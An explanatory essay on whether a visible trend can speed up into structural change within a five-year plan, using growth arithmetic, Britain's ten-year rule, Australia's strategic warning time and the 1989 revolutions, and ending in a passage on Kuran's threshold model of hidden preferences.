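# Can a dramatic future arrive within five years? Trends that accelerated, and how forecasters judged them

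## The argument, its terms and its arithmetic

A planning horizon is how far ahead an organisation looks when it commits money, people or policy. Five years is a common choice. Most American companies dropped ten-year plans long ago for plans of three to five years, according to Corporate Board Member's *Shareholder Pressure, AI And Economic Volatility Erode Long-Term Planning, Survey Finds*. Planners who work on that scale tend to expect changes in sales and budgets but little structural change. They assume that the plan will end with the same kind of government, the same main sources of electricity and roughly the same way of working as when it began.

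Pierre Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, granted that forecasts built on continuity are reasonably accurate more often than not, because the world often doesn't change much. Wack, who had headed the business environment division in Royal Dutch/Shell's planning department, quoted the sociologist William Ogburn: "Revolutions are rare and evolution is the rule." But he objected that such forecasts fail at major shifts, when managers most need them. His example was a well-respected oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand. By 1984, actual demand was far outside the range the company had thought possible.

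### The argument in premises

The case against assuming continuity runs as follows:

1. Some trends are visible now.
2. Such trends can speed up sharply.
3. When they do, structural change can follow within about five years.
4. So a five-year plan that assumes continuity is unsafe.

A trend here is a change that people can already see in data or events before the forecast period starts, which excludes sudden events that come without warning. Wack used a similar idea, "predetermined elements", for events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, flooding will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. The trends in this argument are also already under way, but nobody can reliably predict when their consequences will arrive.

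Structural change means a lasting change in how a system works, such as who governs, what supplies most of the electricity, or where people do their jobs. A country changes structurally when it stops getting most of its electricity from coal, but not when it burns 10% more coal.

Hardly anyone disputes that some trends are visible, so the historical cases test the two middle claims, that visible trends can speed up sharply and that structural change can follow within five years. In some of these cases, people expected an acceleration that didn't come.

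The argument is weakest in its use of the word "can", which appears in both of those claims. A handful of good examples is enough to prove that something can happen. Getting from there to "unsafe" also requires knowing how often such events have occurred in comparable periods (the base rate) and how much would be lost by preparing for a change that never comes. Shell's planners took the second question seriously. Once they had convinced themselves in 1973 that an oil disruption was coming, they also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which it was delayed by 5 years and by 15. They believed neither, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a disruption that didn't happen.

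### Two meanings of "long enough"

"Is five years long enough?" combines the question of whether structural change can happen within five years with the question of whether looking five years ahead leaves enough time to respond. The answers can differ. An organisation that needs twenty-five years to adapt might be unprepared for a change that takes twenty years to arrive, while a company that can rewrite its product in a month may get through a very fast change without a long-range plan.

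Shell faced the question of response time first. In 1965 it introduced Unified Planning Machinery, a system that covered everything from the oil well to the petrol station. It planned six years ahead, the first in detail and the next five in broader lines. Its designers had built it, not quite intentionally, for a world of "more of the same". Shell soon decided that six years was too short, given the lead times of its projects. According to Wack, a new oil facility typically takes 5 years to bring into service and 15 to amortise. On those figures, a six-year plan covers only about one year of a new facility's operation. Shell commissioned experimental studies of the year 2000, and then asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead. Both exercises pointed to a switch from a buyers' to a sellers' market in oil.

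Looking further ahead gave Shell only part of the time it needed. In September 1972 the planners showed top management a set of scenarios in which supply broke down around 1975. The break came in autumn 1973, about a year later. Even 1975 would have been too soon to build a new facility. Managers also had to believe the warning before they could use it, and Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Some responses were still quick enough to be useful. For instance, Shell handed more decisions to its national companies, and Wack credits this with helping it adjust faster to the turbulence.

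Lead times in some fields are now much longer than Shell's. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the costliest American weapon programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and it expects that average to rise. The Pentagon intends programmes on its fast route to finish in 5 years, but 18 of the 40 that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. An armed force that starts a major programme five years before a threat arrives will, on average, get the weapon about seven years too late.

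Companies have meanwhile been looking less far ahead. In *Presidential Address*, Graham (2022) reports that chief financial officers said the information in their corporate plans was reliable only two years ahead, and that this span had shrunk. Only 19% of public-company directors in a survey reported by Corporate Board Member said that their boards ran scenario exercises on five-year assumptions. If the world is changing faster, a forecast for year five is worth less, and companies have less reason to pay for one. A webinar participant raised much the same doubt with KnowledgeWorks, an education organisation that forecasts ten years ahead while also holding that change is accelerating. Swanson (2019) replied in *When You Think About the Future, What's Your Time Horizon?* that school systems change slowly inside even when everything outside them moves fast, and that a distant date frees people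 to question their assumptions. The first reason seems stronger. Faster change outside does not shorten the time a school system or a shipyard needs, so there is still reason to look further ahead even as the forecasts get worse.

A forecast can have a near horizon without assuming continuity. *Cybersecurity Futures 2020*, published in 2016 by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, set out five scenarios for 2020. Work on them began in May 2015, so the project looked about five years ahead. A footnote describes this as "a relatively near-term horizon", but the report looked for discontinuities instead of extrapolating current trends in a straight line. In one scenario, "The New Normal", data breaches pile up gradually, with no single crippling attack, until ordinary users stop believing that anyone can protect them and start to behave differently.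 The trend is slow, but it causes structural change when it crosses a threshold. The four-step argument stresses acceleration and leaves out this route to a very different world.

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity also observed that change "generally happens faster than people expect". The remark is based on practitioners' own experience rather than a count of cases, and the Center declined to say which of its scenarios was more likely. It shows that serious planners thought discontinuity within five years was worth preparing for, but it is very weak evidence of how often such discontinuity happens.

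Governments have since come to use near-term scenarios routinely. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures, grouped by whether progress in artificial intelligence slows, continues or takes off by 2030. It replaces scenarios the office developed in 2023, also for 2030. Advances in AI, rising investment and geopolitical shifts had made those scenarios out of date less than halfway to 2030.

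### Doubling times and acceleration

How much can happen in five years depends first on the doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(5/T) in five years. That factor is 2 for a doubling time of five years, about 5.7 for two years, and 32 for one year. Halving the doubling time squares the factor (5.7 squared is about 32), so a modest error in the rate produces a large error in the outcome.

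All three of these are steady exponential growth. None is acceleration, which here means that the growth rate itself rises and the doubling time gets shorter. People confuse the two because steady exponential growth looks almost flat on an ordinary axis and then shoots up. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32. It gains 1 unit in the first year and 16 in the fifth, which is more than half of the five-year gain. Growth seems to "take off" around year four, but the quantity doubled that year just as it did in each of the other years.

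A logarithmic axis shows whether growth is really accelerating. Equal distances on it stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 16 to 32. Anything that grows by a constant factor therefore makes a straight line, and the slope gives the growth rate. The University of Maryland's *Log transform straightens out exponential growth* (2007) shows this with bacteria that double each generation. An upward bend means the doubling time is getting shorter, so growth is accelerating, while a downward bend means growth is slowing, however steep the ordinary graph looks. A companion page from the university, *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?*, gives the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 as an example of slowing growth. They climb ever more steeply on an ordinary graph, but the factor from one to the next falls from 4 to 2.25 to 1.78 and keeps falling.

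True acceleration makes the planner's problem worse. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every two years, and a planner extrapolates that rate to forecast 5.7-fold growth over the next five years. The forecast is exactly right for two years, but then the doubling time drops to one year. By the end of year five, the quantity is 16 times its starting size, nearly three times what the planner forecast, and nothing in the data indicated the change before year three.

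A trend break is the date at which the growth rate changes, and it is hard to detect soon after it happens. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the test scores of 179 AI models into a single capability scale. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, chose the break date that best fitted the data, and compared the slopes. On simulated data with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two or three months. On average, it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. On the real scores, it put a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for calling an acceleration. They recommend treating a positive result as a reason to look closer. An organisation that wants more certainty has to wait for more data, which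 leaves it less time to respond.

### S-curves

No share of anything can double for ever. Growth that starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, follows an S-curve, or logistic curve. Kleidon, Lesch and Conser (2025), in *Electricity in international comparison*, write it as

dN/dt = r · N · (1 − N/K)

where N is the amount of the new thing (electricity from solar and wind, say), K is the ceiling (all electricity) and r is the growth rate at the start. While N is tiny the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As N approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

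On a logarithmic axis, the share N/K bends as it nears the ceiling, while the odds, N divided by the remainder K − N, follow a straight line all the way up. If one differentiates the odds and substitutes the equation above, the terms in K cancel, so the odds grow at the constant rate r. Kleidon and colleagues plot electricity this way partly because, as they put it, people are notoriously bad at grasping exponential growth. The ratio of German solar and wind power to the rest of the country's generation has grown exponentially for about 25 years.

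The table compares the two kinds of growth over a five-year plan, for a technology that starts with 1% of its market. In one column its share doubles every year, and in the other its odds double every year, starting from 1 to 99.

| Year | Share doubles yearly | Odds double yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 16% | 13.9% |
| 5 | 32% | 24.4% |
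| 6 | 64% | 39.3% |
| 7 | 128% (impossible) | 56.4% |

On the S-curve, the odds in year five are 32 to 99, which is a share of about 24%. That is well below the 32% that annual doubling gives, but both figures are far above what a plan that assumes continuity would contain. A no-change forecast, which predicts that a quantity will stay at its latest value, gives 1%. A straight line through the last two years, when the share rose from 0.5% to 1%, gives 3.5%.

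The columns are nearly the same for the first three years, so a planner cannot tell from early data which curve a technology is on or where its ceiling is. If the technology could only win half the market, the same rule would put it at 7.0% in year three rather than 7.5%, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026), a study of home solar panels, states that good estimates of an S-curve are feasible only with data from after the moment of fastest growth. Its own data met that condition, but the 112,086 installations up to the end of May 2024 were already within about 6% of the estimated ceiling, so the forecast was not much use by then to anyone deciding whether to prepare.

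The same difficulty affects forecasts of AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to measures of AI capability and predicts a plateau in the near future, whereas an exponential curve fitted by the research group METR predicts an ever steeper rise to 2029. The S-curve had the lowest error of the three growth curves the paper compared within its own model. But the paper also estimated that reasoning abilities, the main source of recent gains, would grow fastest at some point after its data end, and estimates of a ceiling are least reliable in that situation.

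An S-curve never accelerates in the strict sense, because its doubling time only lengthens, but its yearly gain in percentage points keeps growing until the halfway mark. A technology can therefore transform a market without a trend break. Whether it does so within a five-year plan depends heavily on its starting share. If its odds double yearly, a technology that starts at 0.1% of the market has 3% after five years, which most planners could ignore, while one that starts at 10% has 78%. The technology in the table, which starts at 1%, takes about six years and eight months to reach half the market. If structural change means supplying most of the power, it misses the five-year window by more than a year and a half.

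## Britain's ten-year rule and the road to war, 1919–1939

On 15 August 1919, nine months after the First World War armistice, Britain's War Cabinet told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. International School History's *The Ten Year Rule* gives a fuller wording, which adds that the services would need no expeditionary force for such a war. Winston Churchill, then Secretary of State for War and Air, had suggested the rule. Governments often make such assumptions, but this one is easy to check against events because it was written down with a number attached, which is rare.

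Spending fell steeply at first. The army cost £974 million in the financial year 1918–19, £95.1 million in 1921–22 and about £45 million the year after. For all three services, International School History gives a fall from £692 million in 1919–20 to £115 million in 1921–22. The second figure looks too low, since it would leave less than £20 million for the navy and air force together, at a time when the navy had priority for funding. Much of the early fall would have happened without any rule, because the government was demobilising a wartime army. The long flat stretch that followed, with no rise in defence spending until 1934–35, is better evidence of the rule's effect.

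In 1928 Churchill, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), got the rule changed so that the ten years started afresh every day until the government formally cancelled the rule. The Cabinet did so in March 1932. By then Japan had attacked Manchuria and Shanghai, and the Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three armed services, had complained of great deficiencies in all of them. Hitler became chancellor of Germany ten months after the cancellation, in January 1933, and Britain went to war six years and seven months after that, in September 1939.

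Some accounts date the end of the rule later. The historian Stephen Roskill, quoted by the Lowy Institute, wrote that the government quietly let it lapse in November 1933. Ministers set up a committee that month to examine the state of the forces, so the earlier date probably marks the formal end of the rule and the later one the first serious attempt to act without it.

The ten-year rule was a better forecast than its reputation suggests. No great war came between 1919 and 1929, so the original prediction was right. Under the rolling version, the prediction was renewed every day, and it remained right until September 1929, ten years before the war began. The assumption was false only for its last two and a half years, and nobody could have proved it false at the time, but Britain was still unready for war in 1939.

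### German rearmament and who noticed it

Under the Versailles treaty, Germany spent almost nothing on its forces in the last years of the Weimar Republic, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Armaments Expenditures 1928-1943*. The table shows what followed, with German figures from a student journal, *Populo Spring 2019* (2019), and British figures from an educational site, History Learning Site (2012), which gives the same German percentages from 1935 on.

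| Year | German military spending (billion reichsmarks) | Share of German national income | Share of British national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 1.9 | 3% | – |
| 1934 | 4.1 | 6% | – |
| 1935 | 6.0 | 8% | 2% |
| 1936 | 10.8 | 13% | 5% |
| 1937 | 11.7 | 13% | 7% |
| 1938 | 17.2 | 17% | 8% |
| 1939 | 30.0 | 23% | 22% |

German military spending grew ninefold in the five years to 1938, doubling about every 19 months. By then Germany, still at peace, was putting 17% of its income into its forces. Tooze puts the normal share for countries fighting the First World War at 30–40% of output in *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?*. German spending more than doubled in the first year but hardly rose in 1937. The trend therefore broke sharply in 1933 and fast growth followed, but the growth rate did not keep rising.

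The numbers in the table are less certain than they look. Chambon, in a working paper on the German air force and the labour market, cites an estimate that the military share of national income rose 22-fold between 1933 and 1938, while the table implies about fivefold. Most of that gap could come from the starting figure, if the 1933 share was 0.8% instead of 3%. No one in London had such a table at the time. The Nazi government stopped publishing many of its financial statistics after 1932, and Nathan (1944), in *Germany's Expenditure for War*, still had to work backwards from estimates of total revenue.

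Anyone who extrapolated from the German budget of 1928 would have forecast almost nothing of what was coming, but other signs were visible. Treaty limits held the German army to 100,000 men, but its commander in the early 1920s, Hans von Seeckt, had organised and trained it to expand rapidly, as the Lexington Institute points out. Germany also had the largest potential. N. H. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the official British history of the period, judges that defeat had left Germany potentially stronger than in 1914, because Russia was weaker and France had less capacity to recover. French governments saw the danger and had tried to write long-term controls on Germany into the peace terms, but Britain and America blocked their most radical proposals. British governments wanted Germany back among the European powers on equal terms.

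In 1932 the visible threat was Japan. The Chiefs of Staff were right at least to see it as a sign that the ten-year assumption was no longer safe, and they got the rule cancelled. But the Cabinet added that the cancellation did not justify spending more during the Great Depression.

By 1935 Germany was plainly rearming. France signed a pact with the Soviet Union that year, partly out of fear of a reviving Germany. The British government published its first Defence White Paper in March and made a naval agreement with Germany in June. The dispute in London was now mainly about German aims, and better figures on German arms spending would not have settled it. Many in Britain thought Germany had a fair case for revising the peace treaty, and Gibbs writes that the British took a long time to be convinced that Hitler meant to go further.

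This case supports the claim that a large change can happen within five years, though the war took longer to arrive. A five-year plan that began when Hitler took office would have ended in January 1938, with Europe still at peace but German military spending about six times as high as at the start. A plan that began in January 1935, when the trend was already visible, would have been in its fifth year when war broke out.

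### Why a rolling assumption fails

Suppose a service needs five years to rebuild its strength. Under a fixed rule made in 1919, the earliest war to prepare for comes in 1929, so the work has to start by 1924. Under the rolling rule, the earliest war is always ten years away, so the deadline for starting the work is always five years away.

More generally, if rebuilding takes L years, the latest safe starting date in year t is t + 10 − L. If L is less than ten, that date is always in the future, so only a project that took ten years or more would ever have to begin.

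After 1928 the rule had no fixed deadline to force a review, and the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to cancel it. One mildly worrying year was not enough to justify cancellation, and the next year's budget again assumed ten years of peace, so a series of such years never added up to a warning. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected in the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on strategy, that nobody could ever rule out war for a whole decade ahead, but he lost the argument.

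Cancelling the rule did not restore what the forces had lost. The committee of November 1933 began by measuring the forces' deficiencies against programmes that the services had drawn up in the 1920s and never completed. These included a scheme for a Royal Air Force of 52 squadrons and the naval standard that Britain had accepted in the Washington Treaty of 1922. Gibbs argues that this approach was inadequate from the start, because the programmes belonged to a more hopeful decade and would have been out of date even if completed. He thinks this should have been obvious, but ministers found it hard to admit because the conditions for an adequate programme were repugnant to them.

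It was late July 1935 before the Cabinet told its advisers to set aside the old programmes and plan for what national defence would need by early 1939. The advisers reported in November, and ministers turned the report into policy in the early spring of 1936. Britain had seven and a half years between the end of the ten-year rule and the war, but took the first four to decide what to build, leaving three and a half to build it.

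Britain could raise military spending faster than arms production. The military share of its national income rose from 8% in 1938 to 22% in 1939, almost level with Germany's, though both 1939 figures include the first months of the war. Yet officials were still estimating shortfalls in the output of army guns in April 1939, and Gibbs counts production and labour among the limits on rearmament, alongside Treasury control. It takes years of orders to build up the factories, shipyards and trained staff needed to use a large budget. Germany had started earlier, and between 1937 and 1939 its investment in the munitions industry grew while its arms purchases stagnated.

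Britain therefore had time to see the change coming but not to respond fully. A longer planning horizon would not have helped much, since the rule already covered ten years, twice as long as most corporate plans. A longer horizon helps only if someone has to compare it regularly with how long rebuilding takes.

### How much blame the rule deserves

Historians have argued that the rule was reasonable in 1919. Germany had lost the war, Russia was in revolution, and the public wanted governments to turn to domestic matters. Gibbs stresses that most British people could justify the First World War only as a war to end war, so planning for another seemed close to admitting that the first had been pointless.

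The rule may also have had less effect than its fame suggests. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, judges its impact minimal. Historians of its early years find that it took on its familiar character only between 1924 and 1926, when the Treasury began using it to control the services' budgets. *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26* adds that Churchill, who usually takes the blame, cut those budgets far less between 1925 and 1929 than his predecessors or successors did. He cut only some of the services' proposed programmes and did not reduce their existing strength.

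The main alternative explanation is a shortage of money. The Depression hit just as the rule's assumption became false, and spending stayed down for two years after the Cabinet had dropped the rule. Gibbs attributes the unfinished programmes of 1933 to the rule itself, the view of foreign policy that had made it acceptable, and a shortage of money, which the Depression made worse. The Lexington Institute puts more weight on the rule, which it says left British leaders with a dangerous mindset that made them resist even prudent measures in the 1930s.

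The order of events supports Gibbs's view. The rule ended in March 1932, before Hitler took office, so it cannot have directly stopped anyone from responding to him. If it had been the main obstacle, spending should have risen soon after it ended, but it didn't. The same reluctance to consider another war probably lay behind both the rule and the slow start that followed it. The Chiefs of Staff shared some of that reluctance. They had fought the rule, but Gibbs finds that they substantially supported the appeasement policies of the later 1930s.

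The criticism of the ten-year rule is partly right. Aircraft bought in 1925 would have been of little use in 1940, but steady orders through the 1920s would have kept more factories and designers at work, and Britain lacked both when money for rearmament came. It is hard to say how much difference this would have made.

### Australia gives up its ten years

Australia later based its own defence planning on an assumption of ten years' warning. Defence Connect's *Did we really lose our 10-year warning time* quotes Paul Dibb and Richard Brabin-Smith, who trace the idea to planning documents from the early 1970s. According to these documents, any country in the region would need many years to develop the forces for sustained major operations against Australia. A government review in 1986 put the time at ten years or more.

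The Australian argument was better than the British one. British ministers had made a guess about politics, whereas Australian planners reasoned that no neighbour had the necessary ships, aircraft and transportable forces or could acquire them quickly. In principle, their ten years would start to run down once a neighbour began building these forces, so evidence of a threat could accumulate.

The assumption seems to have had a similar effect on budgets. In a speech published by the Australian Army (2026), its chief called the 1986 conclusions "far more convenient than realistic" and said they had underpinned a fall in defence investment to historic lows. He made the comparison with Britain himself, saying the British had found it far harder to rebuild a military than to reduce one.

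The Australian government dropped its assumption of ten years' strategic warning time in the Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* (2020). The department defined strategic warning time as a country's estimate of how long an adversary would need to launch a major attack once the adversary's intent is clear. According to the update, forces in the region were growing and could deploy faster. Longer-range missiles and offensive cyber and space weapons had shortened the time between a decision to attack and the attack. Coercion short of war, such as interference operations or trade pressure, was already happening and could come with little or no warning. Australia therefore could not expect to have time to adjust its forces gradually, or to build up stocks of munitions and fuel after a threat appeared.

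A 2016 white paper listed six drivers of Australia's security, including the roles of the United States and China and the pace of military modernisation in the region. Four years later, in the update, the Australian Department of Defence judged that the list was still right but that several of the drivers had accelerated, some in ways it had not anticipated. The defence minister said in the Australian Department of Defence's *Speech* (2020) that security had deteriorated far more rapidly than anyone could have predicted in 2016. These are the government's own assessments, made while it was asking for more money, so they are weaker evidence of acceleration than the German spending figures.

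The Australian Government's *Defence Strategic Review* (2023) confirmed the change under a new governing party. Its leads, a former defence chief and a former defence minister, still thought an invasion of Australia was a remote possibility. They argued that an enemy would not need to invade because it could threaten the country's trade and supply routes from long range. They replaced the ten years with three planning periods: 2023 to 2025 for urgent matters, 2026 to 2030, and 2031 onwards. They also recommended a new defence strategy every two years instead of white papers at irregular intervals. A fixed review date directly addresses the British problem, since ministers have to justify the assumption again each time.

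Australia repeated one British mistake for a while. Under the 2020 update, it planned to invest about A$270 billion in defence capability over a decade, up from A$195 billion in the 2016 plan. But the Australian Government found in 2023 that ministers had since announced more than A$42 billion of extra defence spending without adding any money to the budget for it. In *The Sydney Institute* (2024), a speech published by the Australian Department of Defence, the defence minister, Richard Marles, went further and accused the previous government of taking no action after it dropped the assumption. Marles was attacking his political opponents, and the claim is too strong, but the unfunded A$42 billion gives it some support.

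Later official statements have hardened the position. The Australian Department of Defence's *2024 National Defence Strategy* (2024) repeated that the ten-year window had gone. In his *Speech to the National Press Club* in April 2026, Marles (2026) said that the adverse trends had "both intensified and broadened" over the previous two years, and announced a further A$53 billion over the next decade. Much of the public seems to agree. The ANU National Security College's *This is a big step forward on defence for Australia* reports that 68% of Australians think their country is likely to be involved in military conflict within five years, though this is a better measure of worry than of risk.

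Australia has not suffered a major attack, so the decision remains untested. Its forces still face the long lead times that left Britain unprepared. Marles expects steel cutting for the first Australian-built nuclear-powered submarine to begin by the end of the decade, as the review's five-year planning period ends.

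## The fall of communist governments in 1989

The change in Eastern Europe in 1989 took less than seven months, from the Polish elections on 4 June to the flight of Romania's dictator on 22 December. That was much faster than in Britain, which went to war seven and a half years after it dropped its assumption of peace.

The Polish government declared martial law in December 1981 and banned Solidarity, the first independent trade union in the Soviet bloc. After strikes in 1988, the government decided to negotiate, and nine weeks of talks ended in April 1989 with a deal for partly free elections. Solidarity's candidates won every seat open to them in the lower house and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. By September, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Solidarity adviser, was leading the government, and the Soviet Union had not intervened.

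At the same time, Hungary's communists were negotiating an end to their monopoly on power, and in September they let East Germans cross the border into Austria. Tens of thousands left East Germany that summer through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia, until the borders closed on 3 October. The exodus prompted more and more of those who stayed behind to protest openly, according to *October 2, 1989*, an account by the Museum in der Runden Ecke in Leipzig.

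### Leipzig, Monday by Monday

People had been meeting for peace prayers in Leipzig's St Nicholas Church on Mondays since the early 1980s. On 4 September 1989, some of them came out with placards demanding the freedom to travel. The table shows the size of the crowds that followed, taken from *Montagsdemonstrationen 1989*, a teaching resource from Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb). The table also includes counts from the museum, from German History in Documents and Images, and from Schindelbeck's *Jeder bringt noch einen mit* ("Everyone brings one more along").

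| Monday | bpb | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | – |
| 18 September | hundreds | 3,000 (Schindelbeck) |
| 25 September | 5,000–8,000 | about 5,000 (Museum in der Runden Ecke) |
| 2 October | up to 20,000 | 25,000 (Schindelbeck) |
| 9 October | 70,000 | 70,000 (Museum in der Runden Ecke) |
| 16 October | 120,000 | – |
| 23 October | 300,000 | 250,000 (German History in Documents and Images) |
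| 6 November | more than 300,000 | up to 500,000 (Museum in der Runden Ecke) |

By Schindelbeck's figures, the crowd roughly tripled each week from 18 September to 9 October, doubling about every four and a half days. If everyone had brought one more person along each week, it would have doubled every seven days. It grew at about that rate over the next two weeks. Growth then slowed sharply, as it had to in a city of only about half a million people, so the protests followed something like an S-curve.

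The Leipzig march of 9 October could have ended in a massacre. Security forces stood ready at the central station to break it up, but the city's police chief, facing 70,000 peaceful people, suggested a retreat. APuZ (2019), a German magazine of politics and history, argues that the usual list of dates, told as a success story, hides how uncertain the outcome was. The East German leader, Erich Honecker, lost power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

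Bulgaria's leader lost his post to rivals in his own party on 10 November, the day after the Berlin Wall opened. In Prague, police beat student marchers on 17 November. The historian Timothy Garton Ash joked there that ending communist rule had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and might take ten days in Czechoslovakia. By the end of December, the dissident playwright Václav Havel was the country's president. Romania's revolution began in mid-December and was the only one to involve heavy bloodshed. The Soviet Union lasted two more years. A coup by hardliners failed in August 1991, most of the republics declared independence, and Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as president of a dissolved state on 25 December.

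### What people could see, and what they expected

Much of the pressure on these governments had been public knowledge for years. Soviet economic growth had been slowing since the 1960s. Poland could not repay its Western lenders on time and had to reschedule its debts from 1981. Soviet infant mortality rose in the early 1970s, and the authorities then stopped publishing the figures. Solidarity had attracted millions of members in 1980 and 1981. Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, loosened censorship, announced in December 1988 that he would withdraw tens of thousands of troops from Eastern Europe, and held contested Soviet elections in the spring of 1989.

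A few people had gone further and forecast collapse. In *Will the Soviet Union Survive until 1984?*, written in 1969 and published in English in 1970, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik expected a war with China to break the country apart. The Soviet Union lasted seven years past his date and never fought that war. The French demographer Emmanuel Todd, working partly from the mortality figures, argued in 1976 that the system would crumble in ten, twenty or thirty years. In 1980 the American sociologist Randall Collins concluded from geopolitics that the Soviet empire had overextended itself and would lose power over the coming decades. He published this forecast in 1986.

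Amalrik predicted a specific date and was wrong. Todd and Collins were right, but their forecasts covered periods too long for a planner to use. Todd's range, 1986 to 2006, spanned four five-year periods, and he gave no strong reason to favor any one of them.

Professional analysts mostly expected communist rule to continue under strain. An American intelligence estimate of May 1988 on Soviet policy in Eastern Europe treated popular upheaval as an extreme scenario, and its drafters thought Gorbachev would intervene as a last resort to preserve communist rule. Another estimate, from November 1989, predicted that the Soviet domestic crisis would continue beyond the two years it covered, whatever the government did. The Soviet Union dissolved 25 months later. In *The year that changed everything*, Baker recalls working as an analyst whose job was to anticipate events in the region, and says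 that nobody saw the fall of communism coming. Such recollections are hard to check, which is one reason the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s in a form he could score.

The analysts had decent reasons for their view. Half a million East Germans joined a revolt in June 1953 (Lohmann, 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*), and the regime put it down by force. Soviet tanks ended the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and the Prague Spring of 1968, and Polish tanks suppressed Solidarity after its first sixteen months. On the day of the Polish elections, Chinese troops were clearing Tiananmen Square. A forecaster who relied on the base rate would have expected another crackdown, and one nearly happened on 9 October.

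Ordinary West Germans had become somewhat more likely to expect reunification. In 1983, 2% told pollsters they "absolutely" expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future and 5% said "probably", according to figures reproduced by German History in Documents and Images. In 1989 the shares were 6% and 17%, and a third still said no.

The economist Timur Kuran persuaded the Allensbach polling institute to ask East Germans, between 17 February and 15 March 1990, whether they had expected the revolution, and he used the answers in *Now out of Never* (1991). A large majority said it had surprised them. A smaller group said they had expected it, but not so fast. Forecasters who assume that little will change within five years risk the mistake this group described, which is to foresee a change but underestimate its speed.

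Memory makes such answers unreliable, and Lohmann calls the potential for hindsight bias in another survey of the revolution "mind-boggling". In experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which Kuran cites, people who knew how an event had turned out remembered having thought it more likely than they really had. This bias should mostly inflate the number who claimed to have seen the revolution coming, so the surprise was probably at least as widespread as the answers suggest.

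People can also know that a system is failing without expecting it to end soon. According to Humanistische Union's *Die Revolution von 1989* (2009), problems had piled up for years and almost everyone in East Germany realised things could not go on as they were.

### Hidden preferences and thresholds

Kuran presented an explanation for this kind of surprise at a conference in March 1988 and published it in April 1989 as *Sparks and prairie fires*. His cases were the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79. A few weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin predicted in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see the revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978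 that it would succeed, and in December his aides were still looking for a country to take him when his French visa ran out.

Kuran's explanation starts from preference falsification, his term for people misrepresenting what they want because they feel pressure from others. Havel had described it in a 1979 essay about a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan but displays it to avoid trouble, and everyone who walks past sees one more apparent supporter of the government.

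In the model, each person has a private preference x between 0 (the government's position) and 1 (the opposition's), and must publicly back one side or the other. Let S be the share of society that the person expects to back the opposition, with influential people counting for more than others. The two choices are then worth

- backing the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- backing the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

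The functions f and F stand for the social rewards of being on each side, such as safety, company and approval, which rise with the number of people on that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which rises as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. The model leaves out the benefit of living under a better government. Kuran assumes that people ignore this benefit when deciding whether to march, because one person's choice has almost no effect on whether the government falls.

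If, for simplicity, all three functions are linear with the same slope and starting level, the two choices are equally good when S = 1 − x. This value of S is the person's threshold. Someone whose private preference is 0.8 will join once 20% of society has joined, while someone at 0.3 will wait for 70%. If the government adds a penalty d for dissent, measured in the same units, everyone's threshold rises by d/2. When the threat of Soviet military intervention faded, d fell for whole countries at once, lowering thresholds even if nobody disliked communism more than before.

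The sociologist Mark Granovetter had introduced thresholds of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Kuran applied the idea to ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests regardless, which brings the opposition to 10%. Everyone else needs at least 20%, so nobody else joins.

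If the second person's threshold falls from 20% to 10%, that person joins the first, and the opposition reaches 20%. That is enough for the third person to join, which raises it to 30%, and each new protester then brings in the next until nine of the ten are protesting. Only the person with a threshold of 100% stays at home.

| Thresholds (%) | Average threshold | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
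| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 2 |

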